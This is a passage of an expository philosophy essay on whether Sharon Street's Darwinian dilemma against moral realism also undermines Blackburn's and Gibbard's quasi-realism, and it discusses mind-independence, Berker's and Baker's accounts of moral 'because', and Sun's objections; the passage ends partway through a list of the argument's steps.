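# Whether the evolutionary argument against moral realism also applies to quasi-realism

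## Expressivism, moral realism and the evolutionary challenge

Quasi-realism is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. Simon Blackburn named the position, and he and Allan Gibbard are its best-known defenders. Quasi-realists hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude of the speaker, such as disapproval, and does not describe a fact. They also hold that people may go on talking of moral truth and error exactly as before. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can hold both views and still escape the evolutionary argument against moral realism.

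Someone says that cruelty would be wrong even if we all approved of it. She then learns that natural selection helped to shape the attitude behind her remark, because ancestors who recoiled from cruelty within the group co-operated better and left more descendants. Had humans evolved under other pressures, she might not have had this attitude. If cruelty is wrong whatever anyone feels, it seems to be luck that evolution gave her an attitude that matches the moral facts. But her remark seems false if cruelty is wrong only because people like her disapprove of it.

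### The positions

The American philosopher Sharon Street presented the best-known form of the evolutionary challenge in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Her challenge depends on her definition of a realist as anyone who holds that at least some evaluative truths are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. These include desires, approval and disapproval, the unreflective sense that one thing calls for another, and considered judgements about what is good or what one ought to do. A realist would say, for example, that cruelty is wrong and that nothing people feel about it, or would feel after any amount of thought, makes it wrong.

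The word "all" matters here because many antirealists agree that thinking something right does not make it right. Suppose a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has it would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state she would reach by testing her judgements against one another until they cohere. She may then have a reason that she does not yet see. The reason does not depend on that one judgement, but it does depend on her attitudes as a whole, including those she would come to have on reflection. Realists deny even this dependence, so mind-independence in Street's sense means independence from possible attitudes as well as actual ones.

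Street also argues that a view does not become realist by "rigidifying" the word "good". Rigidifying means using our actual attitudes to fix what the word refers to (happiness, say), so that happiness would still be good even if our attitudes changed. But creatures with different attitudes could fix their own word to something else in the same way, and the two groups would then mean different things rather than disagree. Realism in Street's sense requires that they disagree, and that which group is right doesn't depend on either group's attitudes.

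Realists disagree about what moral facts are. Naturalists identify them with natural facts, much as chemists identify water with H2O. Robust realists, whom Street calls non-naturalists, believe in irreducible moral facts that play no causal role in nature.

Expressivists start with the speaker's state of mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, they hold that moral claims express desire-like states and that these states give the claims their meaning. On this view, to call cruelty wrong is to express disapproval of it, not to describe it. Expressivism differs from subjectivism, on which "lying is wrong" reports that the speaker disapproves of lying. If Jones says that lying is wrong and Smith says that it is not, the subjectivist takes each to be reporting their own attitude, and both reports may be accurate. The expressivist can say that they disagree,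 because the attitudes themselves clash. She also doesn't need to posit moral properties, only people and their attitudes, and she can readily explain why sincere moral judgements tend to move people to act.

Quasi-realism is the programme of showing that an expressivist may say everything ordinary moralists say about moral truth, error and independence. Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022), in *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, quote Blackburn's description of a thinker who starts as an antirealist and finds himself "progressively able to mimic the intellectual practices supposedly definitive of realism". A quasi-realist would say, "When I call cruelty wrong, I express disapproval, and anyone who thinks cruelty is fine is mistaken."

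One technical part of the programme deals with sentences such as "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong." A person can assert this without disapproving of lying, so "lying is wrong" cannot express disapproval there, although the words seem to mean what they always mean. Blackburn's early answer was that the whole sentence expresses a commitment to disapprove of getting one's brother to lie if one disapproves of lying. Someone who has that commitment and disapproves of lying, yet does not mind getting her brother to lie, has what he called a fractured sensibility. A sensibility is a person's settled tendency to respond to features of a situation with certain moral attitudes. Philosophers still dispute whether any such logic of attitudes can do everything ordinary logic does, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but the evolutionary challenge would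 remain even if it could.

Talk of truth is easier for expressivists to recover if they accept minimalism about truth, the view that calling a claim true adds nothing beyond making the claim. An expressivist who disapproves of murder can express this by saying that murder is wrong. Minimalism then allows her to say that it is true that murder is wrong, from which it follows that there is at least one moral truth. She can reach this conclusion without finding a moral fact in the world for her attitude to match.

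Sinclair and Chamberlain point out that the premise of this little argument already contains its conclusion, and that the premise is a first-order moral claim, meaning a claim about what is right, wrong, good or bad rather than about the nature of morality. Quasi-realists treat "fact", "belief" and "error" similarly. They take a moral belief to be a stance that people can argue for, dispute and draw consequences from, and attitudes can have all those features. They also read the remark about cruelty as a first-order moral claim, which is known as the internal reading. They still deny that goodness is the kind of property that realists believe in. They can accept nearly every moral claim a realist makes, but they disagree with her about what people are doing when they make it.

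Street's own view is Humean constructivism, on which an agent's reasons are fixed by what follows from that agent's own evaluative standpoint, whose content is contingent. On this view, Caligula has reason to stop torturing people only if that follows from something he himself values. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a set of lecture notes on Street's work, gives everyday examples. A woman who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome at once, and who knows that only a plane will get her there, cannot judge in full awareness that she has no reason at all to board one. Because her own judgement sets the standard, she has a reason to board even if she has not found out about the plane. In a harder case, Beth judges that she should eat the bowl of chili in front of her and also that she should live a long life, but she has a fatal peanut allergy and does not know that the chili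 contains peanuts. For Street, the judgement that is more deeply Beth's prevails, where depth depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other values. People can therefore be wrong about their reasons. However, an ideally coherent Caligula might not be wrong about his, and Street has had to argue at length that this consequence is less shocking than it sounds.

### The Darwinian dilemma

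Street starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of our evaluative judgements. Part of her evidence is the pattern of those judgements. People in most times and places think that they have more duties to their own children than to strangers, and that another person's help is a reason to help in return. It would be consistent to think instead that we owe more to strangers than to our children, or that a kindness is a reason to harm the person who did it. But hardly anybody believes such things, and creatures who acted on them would have left few descendants. Biologists' theories of kin selection and reciprocal altruism explain why the familiar judgements are so common. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food with them, which suggests that part of the human outlook is older than our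 species.

The influence Street has in mind is indirect. Our ancestors plausibly inherited crude tendencies to experience some responses as called for, like whatever draws a bird towards feeding its young. Nobody inherits the judgement that we ought to help those who help us. Language and reflection came later, and reflective people sometimes disown the tendencies they find in themselves. Street's argument requires only that if those basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been very different too. If humans had evolved like lions, males might regard killing another male's offspring as the natural thing to do, and females might not hold it against them.

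Street offers her evolutionary account as informed speculation, and says her philosophical conclusions depend on its being roughly right. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, insists that the empirical side of the argument matters and notes that some realists reject it because they think evolution is the wrong place to look for an explanation of the moral beliefs we endorse. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* raises a similar doubt by comparing moral beliefs with competent mathematical ones. If people sometimes believe a moral truth because they have recognised it, a purely causal account leaves something out, as it would in mathematics. Sinclair and Chamberlain concede that evolutionary hypotheses cover tendencies in populations, so explaining one person's belief also requires facts about her upbringing, psychology and culture. But they think it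 plausible that moral truth plays no part in those further explanations either. Street's premise is hard to resist if it is only that selection had a large influence on our moral beliefs, but she has to argue for the stronger claim that insight into moral truth had none.

The realist must explain how the evolutionary influence relates to the independent moral truths. The two horns of the dilemma are to deny that there is any relation and to affirm one.

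Suppose the realist denies that natural selection bears any relation to the evaluative truths. She must then regard it as a distorting influence, since it favoured whatever judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce. Street compares our moral history to a voyage to Bermuda in a boat steered only by wind and tide. The boat might arrive, but only by chance, because wind and tide have nothing to do with where the passengers want to go. Creatures might value a vast number of things, and it would be astonishing luck if the ones worth valuing were also the ones that helped our ancestors to reproduce. Without that luck, most of our evaluative judgements are probably false.

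A natural objection is that people can correct evolution's influence on their values by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but she denies that it is free of that influence. When we reflect on a value, we assess it in light of other values that we hold fixed for the time being, and evolution shaped those too. If our values are unreliable as a whole, using some of them to assess the others will not help. The comparison with ordinary factual error does not help the realist much either, since in science we have no comparable reason to think that our starting beliefs were mostly wrong.

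The realist may instead affirm a relation, most obviously that selection tracked the truth. On this view, which Street calls the tracking account, ancestors who could tell what they had reason to do fared better than those who could not. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that selection may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons as it favoured the cheetah's speed. Street observes that the tracking account is a hypothesis about evolution and must compete with others on scientific terms.

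The adaptive link account, the rival to the tracking account, holds that certain judgements spread because they connected our ancestors' circumstances with useful behaviour, regardless of whether the judgements were true. A reflex makes a hand withdraw from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap closes its leaf when an insect lands on it. Similarly, the judgement that we have reason to return a favour connects being helped with helping back, by making the response feel called for. Street acknowledges that a reflex differs greatly from a conscious judgement that a person can question and revise. But she argues that, from the standpoint of biology, both exist to get an organism to respond in ways that aid survival and reproduction.

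She prefers the adaptive link account partly because it explains the spread of the judgements more simply, without independent moral truths. It is also clearer. Noticing predators helps an animal survive, but many truths are useless to an organism. Most animals would gain nothing from detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves and would waste energy on the organs needed to do it. An irreducible moral truth cannot physically harm anyone as a predator or a fire can, so the realist still has to explain how perceiving one helped our ancestors. The dilemma does not threaten realism about fires and predators, because the best explanation of our ability to spot them mentions actual fires and predators.

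Finally, the adaptive link account better explains which judgements people make and which they do not. The widespread inclination to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group has a plausible evolutionary history, since favouring the group tended to direct help towards relatives and those likely to return it. Yet many of us now think that the inclination is mistaken, and a defender of tracking cannot explain it by saying that our ancestors perceived a truth. The adaptive link account can also explain why nobody judges that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, since nobody would have benefited from making that judgement. A defender of tracking may be correct to add that the judgement is false, but its falsity does not explain why nobody makes it.

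This part of the argument is strong but incomplete. The second set of notes in *Applications in Metaethics* observes that the adaptive link account assumes a tight connection between judging and being moved to act, and that many judgements, such as the judgement that an action is permitted but not required, seem to lack one. The account also leaves it unclear why evolution did not supply the motives without the judgements. Street's suggestion that judgement is more flexible than reflex is reasonable but brief. These gaps count against the simplicity of her explanation, but they do not by themselves give moral truth a role in it.

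Realists have looked for a way round both horns, and Street considers two early attempts. A naturalist may say that moral facts are natural facts, and that selection equipped us to notice natural facts. Street replies that we have to use our moral judgements to work out which natural facts are the moral ones, so that the question of how evolution relates to the truth returns at that point. Others propose that moral insight is a by-product of some other useful capacity, as our talent for astrophysics presumably is. She answers that an accurate and specialised faculty is no more likely to arise by accident than a working eye, and that if it was not an accident the realist must again explain the connection. (Later realists appeal to some third fact that makes a judgement both useful and true.)

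### What the argument is meant to refute

Street concludes that realism is false, not that our moral beliefs are unjustified. Readers who miss this can easily misunderstand what her argument threatens.

Her dilemma belongs to a family of debunking arguments, which start from how beliefs are, or are not, explained and conclude that the beliefs are unjustified, or that a theory implying they are unjustified is defective. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the simplest pattern. The causal premise is that a certain process explains a belief, the epistemic premise is that this process does not track the truth, and the conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. For example, a person who decides what to believe by tossing a coin has an unjustified belief, because nothing connects the toss with the facts. Kahane adds that such an argument cannot show the belief to be false,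 since the toss may have happened to give the right answer.

Sinclair and Chamberlain distinguish two uses of the pattern. In a sceptical debunking argument, the loss of justification is the final result: our moral beliefs have no good standing, and we must live with that. In a conditional debunking argument, the loss of justification is something that would follow if a certain theory were true, and the author uses it to discredit the theory. Street's argument is of the conditional kind, and its structure is short:

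1. If realism is true, then most of our evaluative judgements are probably false.
2. It is not the case that most of our evaluative judgements are probably false.
3. So realism is not true.

Street's dilemma supports only the first line. The second is an assumption she expects her opponents to share, since few realists want to give up moral knowledge. As *Applications in Metaethics* points out, she has therefore shown at most that one must choose between antirealism and scepticism. A realist who prefers scepticism can accept the first line without accepting the second.

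A debunking argument also differs from a reliability challenge, which is the demand to explain why our moral beliefs are mostly true, granting that they are. The demand is not a criticism of those beliefs. The challenge is easy to meet for beliefs about nearby furniture, because perception links them causally to the furniture. It is much harder for robust realists to meet for moral beliefs, and Sinclair and Chamberlain note that a failure to meet it could become a premise in a conditional debunking argument.

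Street says that any cause could replace natural selection in the argument if it met two conditions. Its influence must be wide enough to lead to scepticism if we regard it as distorting, and the best scientific explanation of that influence must not need independent moral truths.

### Why expressivism seemed immune

Antirealists like Street avoid the evolutionary challenge by reversing the order of explanation. On their view, natural selection gave us a starting stock of attitudes, and what is good depends on what those attitudes support once we have tested them against one another. Breaking a bone is bad because we evolved to take it as bad and the judgement survives scrutiny from the rest of our values. It is therefore no coincidence that the judgements evolution favoured overlap with the true ones. Schafer (2016), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments, Explanatory Structure, and Anti-Realism*,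 argues more generally that if moral facts depend on our sentiments, and our judgements respond to the same sentiments, it is relatively easy to explain why the two agree. But *Applications in Metaethics* objects that Humean constructivism secures only my judgements about my own reasons, while most of my judgements about reasons concern other people, whose reasons depend on their attitudes and not on mine.

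Expressivists appeared to be safer still. If a moral judgement expresses an attitude and does not describe anything, there is no independent fact that evolution could have led us to get wrong. Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking presupposes objectivism about values, and that a successful anti-objectivist account of moral language should leave our first-order moral beliefs unchanged. Expressivists had also been proposing something like the adaptive link account for years. Street cites Blackburn, who had written that an evaluative attitude's "function is to mediate the move from features of a situation to a reaction", and Gibbard, who had written that normative judgements evolved to govern action, belief and emotion. Both treated this kind of account, which robust realists find embarrassing, as part of the evidence for their view.

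The quasi-realist cannot add the constructivist's defence to this one. She thinks that cruelty would be wrong even if we approved of it, and minimalism lets her call that true. She therefore accepts that some moral truths do not depend on our attitudes, which is almost the same wording Street used to define realism. Whether she escapes Street's argument depends entirely on what she means by those words. In a note to her 2006 paper, Street described quasi-realism as a "very different brand of realism" in an "uneasy position" between the two camps, and set it aside for lack of space. In 2011 she returned to it and argued that quasi-realists face the same dilemma.

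## How a quasi-realist says cruelty would be wrong even if we approved of it

Blackburn explains such remarks with the example of kicking dogs. Most people think that kicking dogs for fun is wrong, and they would deny that it is wrong because we disapprove of it. An expressivist seems to have trouble agreeing with that denial, because if calling the kick wrong only expresses disapproval, then disapproval looks like the only thing that could make it wrong. *Quasi-Dependence* (Berker 2020) describes how Blackburn and Gibbard avoid this result. They rely on the internal reading, on which the suggestion that our disapproval makes the kicking wrong is itself a moral claim. A quasi-realist can then reject it like any other bad moral claim.

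### Judging the imagined case

Blackburn takes the dependence claim "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" to mean the same as the counterfactual "If we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong." He then asks what attitude a person would express by saying this. Roughly, whatever the right account of moral conditionals, she would be letting her verdict on the kicking depend on people's opinions of it. That is a moral stance, so the counterfactual is a first-order moral claim ("Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing," he writes), and Blackburn finds it repugnant.

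Suppose a man kicks a dog for amusement, and the dog yelps and limps away. In the first situation, everybody who hears of it disapproves, as we do. In the second, the kick is just as hard and the dog suffers just as much, but people, including the speaker, have come to find such things funny. Anyone living there would say the kick was not wrong, but we are asking the speaker as she is now, and she can answer only from her present attitudes. She disapproves of the kick in the second situation too, since the dog is in as much pain as before. She may even think that situation worse, because nobody is left to object. So she denies that kicking dogs would be all right if we approved of it. Her denial expresses the disapproval she has now, directed at a case in which she would not have it.

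The quasi-realist uses her present disapproval to judge the second situation, including the laughter. Expressivism seems to make wrongness depend on attitudes only if we confuse her disapproval with the laughter. Similarly, we can say that there were dinosaurs long before anyone had the word "dinosaur", although we need the word to say so. The quasi-realist can also admit that if she had grown up among the people who laugh, she would have thought the kick was fine, but that is a fact about her upbringing. To conclude that the kick would have been fine, she would need a moral principle that makes wrongness depend on opinion, and she rejects that principle.

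Blackburn's idea of a sensibility helps to show why a quasi-realist denies that our approval would make cruelty right. A person with one sensibility might disapprove of kicking a dog because she is aware that the dog is in pain. A person with another might disapprove or approve depending on what she believes most people feel about it. When most people disapprove, both condemn the kick, so we can't tell them apart by their verdicts. When most people approve and laugh, the first person still condemns the kick, while the second joins in the laughter. Most of us would rather be like the first person, and would rather our children were too, because the second is indifferent to the dog. Sun (2022), in *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence*, states the resulting view as the rule that we should not form moral commitments in response to beliefs about which moral commitments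 we have.

Gibbard reaches the same result with plans in place of disapproval. On his view, to think that something is the thing to do in a situation is to plan to do it if in that situation, and a person can plan for situations she will never face. She can therefore plan now not to kick dogs for fun, even for the case in which she is someone who plans to kick them. A woman going to a party does something similar when she decides to take a taxi home even if she feels like driving by midnight. The comparison is imperfect, because the woman can give her car keys to a friend, whereas nothing the planner does now will restrain the dog-kicker she imagines being. But Gibbard needs the plan only to be something a person can accept now, whether or not it is useful, so that her talk of what would be wrong has an attitude to express.

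### Three grades of independence

People who say that right and wrong do not depend on what we think may have any of three things in mind:

1. *Independence from my present attitudes.* The kick is not wrong just because I disapprove of it. Warenski, in *Defending Moral Mind-Independence*, counts this as a central feature of ordinary moral thought: judging something to be wrong does not thereby make it wrong.
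2. *Independence from everyone's actual attitudes.* The kick would be wrong even if every living person approved of it. Someone can accept this and still think that wrongness depends on what people would come to think after enough reflection.
3. *Independence from all possible attitudes.* The kick is wrong, and nothing that anyone feels or would feel makes it so. *I Can't Relax! You're Driving Me Quasi!* (2017) defines mind-independence in this way, as the absence of any constitutive dependence on the actual or hypothetical responses of any agent.

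A view is realist in Street's sense only if it holds that moral facts are independent of all possible attitudes. Projectivism is roughly the idea that we project our feelings onto the things we judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that whether a projectivist counts as a moral realist depends on which relation between moral facts and mental activity we use as the test.

The internal reading easily delivers independence from my present attitudes and from everyone's actual attitudes. The speaker imagines that she approves of the kick, or that everybody does, and she condemns it in both cases. She can go further and imagine people who approve after a lifetime of careful thought, or creatures who evolved to enjoy the sight of an animal in pain. She condemns the kick there too, and can sum up her verdicts by saying that it is wrong to kick a dog for fun in any possible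 situation, whatever anyone in it feels. (It is harder to say whether she can find fault with the deepest of the attitudes she is judging with.)

Gibbard generalises in this way by using "hyperstates". Morton, in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, describes these as consistent extensions of a person's present state of mind in which she has a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every contingency. Nobody could be in such a state, but we can ask what a person's plans would include if she completed them without changing her mind. If every completion rules out kicking dogs for fun, including in the contingencies where she likes doing it, then her opposition to it does not vary with anybody's attitudes.

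This is still not quite what the realist wanted. A philosopher who rigidifies "wrong", fixing it to whatever people actually disapprove of, also says that the kick is wrong in the second situation. Her verdict doesn't change with the attitudes she imagines, but she still holds that our attitudes make the kick wrong. Unlike this philosopher, the quasi-realist can say that she disagrees with the people who laugh. But she also wants to deny that our actual disapproval makes the kick wrong, and she can't express that denial just by saying what would be true in other situations.

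### Whether "because" means more than "if"

Most of Blackburn's critics have accused him of ignoring a second, metaethical sense of the dependence claim, in which he must accept it. Berker thinks the trouble starts earlier, when Blackburn replaces "because" with a counterfactual. Suppose that an act is right if and only if it maximises happiness, and that a certain act does so. If the act did not maximise happiness, it would not be right, and if it were not right, it would not maximise happiness. The counterfactuals hold in both directions, but the dependence runs in only one, since the act is right because it maximises happiness and not the other way round.

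Blackburn might fall back on the weaker view that the dependence claim only implies the counterfactual, so that rejecting the counterfactual is still enough to reject dependence. Berker answers that quasi-realists would still have no account of what the dependence claim means, and so no reason to think it has this implication. He also doubts that it does, because a thing can have more than one sufficient ground. Someone might hold that the dog's pain and our disapproval are each enough to make the kick wrong. She would agree with Blackburn that the kick would be wrong even if we approved of it, but she would still believe that our disapproval makes it wrong, which is what he is trying to deny.

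Berker's repair starts from two uses of "because". In "The banner is red because it is crimson", the word introduces what makes something so, which philosophers call its ground. In "She dislikes him because he's an inveterate liar", it introduces a person's basis for an attitude. Expressivists should be able to accept the second use, since everyone agrees that people disapprove of things for reasons. Berker proposes that they use it to explain moral claims that involve the first. On this proposal, a person who says that kicking dogs is wrong because it causes them pain expresses disapproval of kicking dogs that rests on her belief that it causes them pain. This explains why she must accept both that kicking dogs is wrong and that it hurts them, since otherwise she would lack part of the state of mind she is expressing. The proposal also suits Gibbard's view, since "Packing now is the thing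 to do because otherwise we will miss the train" can be read as expressing a plan to pack that rests on a belief about the train.

On this account, someone who says that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it expresses disapproval that rests on a belief about our own disapproval. The quasi-realist's disapproval does not rest on such a belief, and she thinks badly of anyone whose disapproval does. She is still taking a moral position, so the internal reading survives, but she now objects to what someone's attitude actually rests on rather than to its disappearance in an imagined case. The new version also deals with the rigidifier and the believer in two grounds, who both passed the counterfactual test, because they count opinion as a reason for condemning the kick and she does not. Berker considers a critic who moves up a level and says that our love of dogs is why their pain makes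 kicking them wrong. The quasi-realist can answer in the same way, because her concern about the pain does not rest on any belief that we love dogs.

The repair is incomplete because Berker leaves open how to extend his account to negated claims, and the claim of independence is a negation. The speaker must do more than lack disapproval that rests on our opinions, since someone who has never thought about dogs lacks it too. She needs an attitude that opposes such disapproval, and the obvious candidate is disapproval of treating our opinions as the reason. That would bring her back to the rule in Sun's formulation, but an expressivist would have to show that ordinary negation yields this attitude.

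Berker worries more about a different sentence, "I disapprove of kicking dogs because it is wrong." Many people want to say this and also deny that our disapproval makes it wrong. But for an expressivist of Blackburn's kind, believing that kicking dogs is wrong is disapproving of it, so the speaker seems to be basing the disapproval on itself. Gibbard and Gideon Rosen suggested to Berker that we should not say such things and should mention the dog's pain instead. Berker replies that quasi-realists must still explain what a person would mean by saying it, and he sees no good way for them to do so. This is a gap in their account of ordinary speech, but it concerns the basis of our disapproval, so a quasi-realist can admit it and still deny that the wrongness depends on what we feel.

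Baker (2021), in *If You're Quasi-Explaining, You're Quasi-Losing*, argues that Berker's account often gets explanations backwards. People commonly accept a general moral principle because it makes sense of judgements they have already made. Someone who disapproves of lying, theft and promise-breaking may come to think that all three involve treating people as mere means, and so come to disapprove of that. Her disapproval of treating people as mere means then rests partly on her disapproval of lying. Berker's account implies that she should say treating people as mere means is wrong because lying is wrong, but she believes the reverse. Berker could reply that moral "because" might express only certain kinds of basis, such as those that involve no inference, which is a possibility he allows. He would then have to say which kinds count without simply choosing the ones that match what makes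 things wrong.

Baker's alternative is to explain moral "because" without any relation of grounding. A parent may order a child to go to her room because she told her brother to shut up. An order states no fact, so nothing can ground it, but the parent's explanation makes sense because it implies a more general order about how to treat one's family. Mathematicians also explain by generalising, as Baker shows with an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. Type any row, column or diagonal of a calculator's number pad and then type it backwards, and the result is a number such as 123321 or 159951. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37. We could check this by dividing each of them, but we would still wonder why it was so. A better proof uses the fact that the first three digits always have the form *a*, *a* + *d*, *a* + 2*d*. Every such number is therefore equal to

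111111*a* + 12210*d* = 1221(91*a* + 10*d*),

and 1221 is 37 × 33. The proof explains the result by deriving it from something else that all the numbers have in common.

According to Baker, "Lying is wrong because it treats people as mere means" works similarly. It conveys a short argument with an unstated premise, that treating people as mere means is wrong. We want such premises because moral talk helps people co-ordinate what they do and feel, and a general principle covers cases nobody has discussed yet. An expressivist who can account for ordinary logical inference needs nothing more. Saying that lying treats people as mere means because it is wrong sounds odd because it responds to a different sort of question, about what makes lying a way of treating people as mere means, which the wrongness of lying doesn't answer.

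Baker does not discuss the claim that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it, but the account extends to it. The unstated premise would be the moral principle that whatever we disapprove of is wrong, which the quasi-realist can reject by pointing to harmless things that people have disapproved of. The account has more difficulty when disapproval is a good guide to what is wrong. Suppose the quasi-realist thinks that whatever we would disapprove of after full reflection is wrong. She then accepts the corresponding premise, but she still does not think that our reflective disapproval makes those things wrong.

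The nearest case in Baker's paper is "Lying is wrong because my mother told me it's wrong", which has the right form but sounds like a report of evidence. Baker explains this by saying that the sentence adds little to anyone's understanding, since it doesn't help with acts the mother never mentioned and is of little help to people who did not know her. This explanation is less convincing for reflective disapproval, which would cover every act and isn't specific to one family. Berker's account handles the case better because it appeals to the basis of the speaker's disapproval, which is the pain if she has thought about the dog.

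Baker also distinguishes real properties, which ground other properties or have grounds themselves, from the properties that interest quasi-realists, such as wrongness, which do neither. If so, wrongness does not depend on anyone's attitudes, actual or possible, because it does not depend metaphysically on anything. This gives the quasi-realist the strongest of the three kinds of independence, but not in the form that realists defend. In *Moral Stance-Independence*, Cuneo has realists claim that some moral facts have a full metaphysical story that includes no attitudes, whereas on Baker's view moral facts have no metaphysical story.

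### Whether independence is a moral claim at all

Sun objects that the internal reading, even if a quasi-realist can hold it consistently, is not what people mean. Ordinary speakers reject both of Sun's example counterfactuals, "If I thought this was wrong, it would be wrong" and "If I did not think it was wrong, it would not be wrong." On the internal reading, they are rejecting a bad way of forming moral views, but most philosophers take them to be saying that moral facts do not vary with our opinions. One side must have misunderstood a sentence that everybody uses, which is surprising because people can usually tell a claim about how to act from a description of how things are.

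Sun argues that cognitivists, who think moral judgements are beliefs rather than desire-like attitudes, can better explain why the other side misread the sentence. If cognitivists are right, expressivists misread it because they believe in moral facts only in the minimal sense, so they had to find something else for it to mean. If expressivists are right, cognitivists had no such motive. The internal reading makes the sentence a first-order moral claim, which is compatible with any theory of what moral claims mean, so a cognitivist could have accepted that reading and kept her theory. But the argument is weaker than Sun thinks, since people can misread a sentence without having a motive to. A philosopher who already believes in moral facts will naturally suppose that talk of what wrongness depends on is about those facts, just as talk of what the tides depend on is about the tides.

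Sun's second argument concerns people without philosophical training, who have no theory to protect. They often object that expressivism makes morality depend on our minds, which suggests that they also think of independence as a feature of morality. Sun supports this with a thought experiment about a community whose members agree with us that thinking something wrong does not make it wrong. A catastrophe transforms their characters, and they change their moral views on everything. Sun expects almost everyone to say that these people would still not think that their opinions settle what is wrong, provided they take their new views seriously. But if independence were a moral view, we should expect it to have changed along with the others. We can easily imagine, for example, that they have given up the principle that it is wrong to kill the innocent.

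A quasi-realist could reply that independence is a moral claim with a special status, since we might suspect that people who denied it were talking about their tastes rather than morality. Sun answers that the wrongness of torturing babies for fun seems to have this status too, and nobody takes that for a claim about the nature of morality. Neil Sinclair had given a more specific defence in *Free Thinking for Expressivists* (2008). He argued that moral statements serve to co-ordinate people's attitudes and actions, and that they can do so only if the people who use them accept independence. Anyone who makes moral judgements must therefore accept it, whatever else she values. Sun responds by changing the story so that the catastrophe alters only what people are disposed to think, before any of them has started to judge anything. Sinclair's argument does not apply to people who are not making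 moral judgements, yet we still expect them to be disposed to accept independence. But Sinclair can expect this too, because being disposed to accept independence only means that they will accept it once they start making moral judgements, and he holds that nobody can make moral judgements without accepting it.

Independence would also survive the catastrophe for a simpler reason. Both of Sun's counterfactuals are about the speaker's own opinion. A person who is wondering whether an act is wrong cannot find out by asking whether she thinks it is wrong, since that is what she is trying to decide. She needs to look at the act, however strange her other values are. The same is not true of other people's opinions. After the catastrophe, the community might decide that whatever its elders approve of is right. We would consider this a bad moral view and argue against it by describing what the elders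 approve of. The internal reading seems natural here, although the question is still whether attitudes make things right.

Philosophers also disagree about whether ordinary moral experience favours independence. Kalde (2019), in *Against Moral Mind-Independence*, argues that constructivism accounts for this experience better than realism or quasi-realism does.

Sun accepts that the internal reading, if correct, would protect quasi-realists from Street's argument. Someone who disapproves of consulting our own opinions about kicking dogs is not saying that the kick has some further feature that evolution might have led us to miss. Street accepts Gibbard's account of what claims of independence mean, but argues that the Darwinian dilemma still applies to quasi-realists.

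## Street's argument that quasi-realists face the same dilemma

Street makes this argument in *Mind-Independence Without the Mystery* (2011). She allows quasi-realists to treat the independence of moral truth as a first-order moral claim and to explain the claim by the attitude it expresses, but she thinks they should reject the claim. If some moral truths hold whatever anyone feels, it is hard to see how creatures with evolved feelings could recognise them, and she argues that an expressivist theory of meaning does nothing to make this easier to see. Berker's *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* (2014) lists several other papers in which she grants, for the sake of argument, that the claim is a first-order moral one.

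Blackburn and Gibbard usually tell their critics that a question about the status of moral truths is really a moral question. That reply is less useful against Street, because people already ask something like her question about their own values. A father may say that his sense of fairness is unreliable when his children are involved. An expressivist can interpret him as expressing distrust of his first reactions, which leads him to give them less weight. The expressivist then seems able to understand someone who says that human beings are probably hopeless at recognising what they have reason to do, since that person expresses a similar distrust of all our values at once. Street argues that a quasi-realist who knows where her values came from ought to share this distrust.

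### What Ann and Ben agree about

The argument covers all normative truths, meaning truths about what there is reason to do, think or feel. Street imagines two people, Ann and Ben, with opposed standards. Ben thinks, say, that kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Ann grew up in a harsher place and thinks that kicking dogs would be fine even if everyone condemned it. We can suppose that they disagree about almost everything else. Yet both say, "There are independent normative truths," and they seem to agree about something in saying so. If a friend tells them that right and wrong always depend on somebody's attitudes, both will think the friend is mistaken.

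Gibbard explains what Ann and Ben agree about in terms of plans, and Street accepts his explanation. Ben's plan forbids kicking dogs, even in situations in which he would plan differently. Ann's plan allows it, and she also keeps hers for situations in which she would plan differently. Each can also believe that there is some such plan to keep, without saying which. Gibbard's hyperstates, in which a person has settled every question of fact and every plan, make this more precise. Let *H* be the set of hyperstates that contain at least one verdict on a particular kind of act that stays the same however people's attitudes vary. To believe that there are independent normative truths is to rule out every hyperstate outside *H*. Every hyperstate that completes Ann's or Ben's state of mind is in *H*, but none completes both, because it would have to both forbid and allow kicking dogs.

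Ann and Ben are realists in Street's sense only if the verdict stays the same under every possible change in attitudes. She calls what they both believe in the "independent normative truth as such", a phrase that leaves open what that truth is. Ben learns little by asking whether evolution led him to see that kicking dogs is wrong, because he already thinks it is. But he can also ask whether evolution was likely to lead him to the independent normative truth, whatever that turns out to be, and his own opinion about dogs seems to be no help in answering that question.

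We reason like this about other subjects. Suppose Ann is sure the butler killed the colonel and Ben is sure the gardener did, but they then discover that a hypnotist who knew nothing about the crime planted both convictions. Ann would not persuade anyone by reasoning that the butler is guilty, that the hypnotist made her suspect him, and that she was therefore lucky. We expect her to set her conviction aside, think of the culprit simply as whoever killed the colonel, and ask how likely the hypnotist was to lead her to that person. Street thinks Ann and Ben should treat natural selection's influence on their values the same way. The comparison favours Street in one respect, because a detective who has set aside her suspicions can still look for fingerprints, but it is less clear what evidence about right and wrong remains once a person has set aside all her values.

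### The steps of the argument

Street's dilemma now applies to the quasi-realist as follows:

1. Quasi-realists believe that there are independent normative truths, in the sense in which Ann and Ben both believe it.
2. Natural selection had a large influence on our normative judgements.
3. This influence pushed our judgements towards the independent normative truth, away from it, or in directions that had nothing to do with it.
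4. If it pushed them away or in unrelated directions, we are probably hopeless at recognising the independent normative truth.
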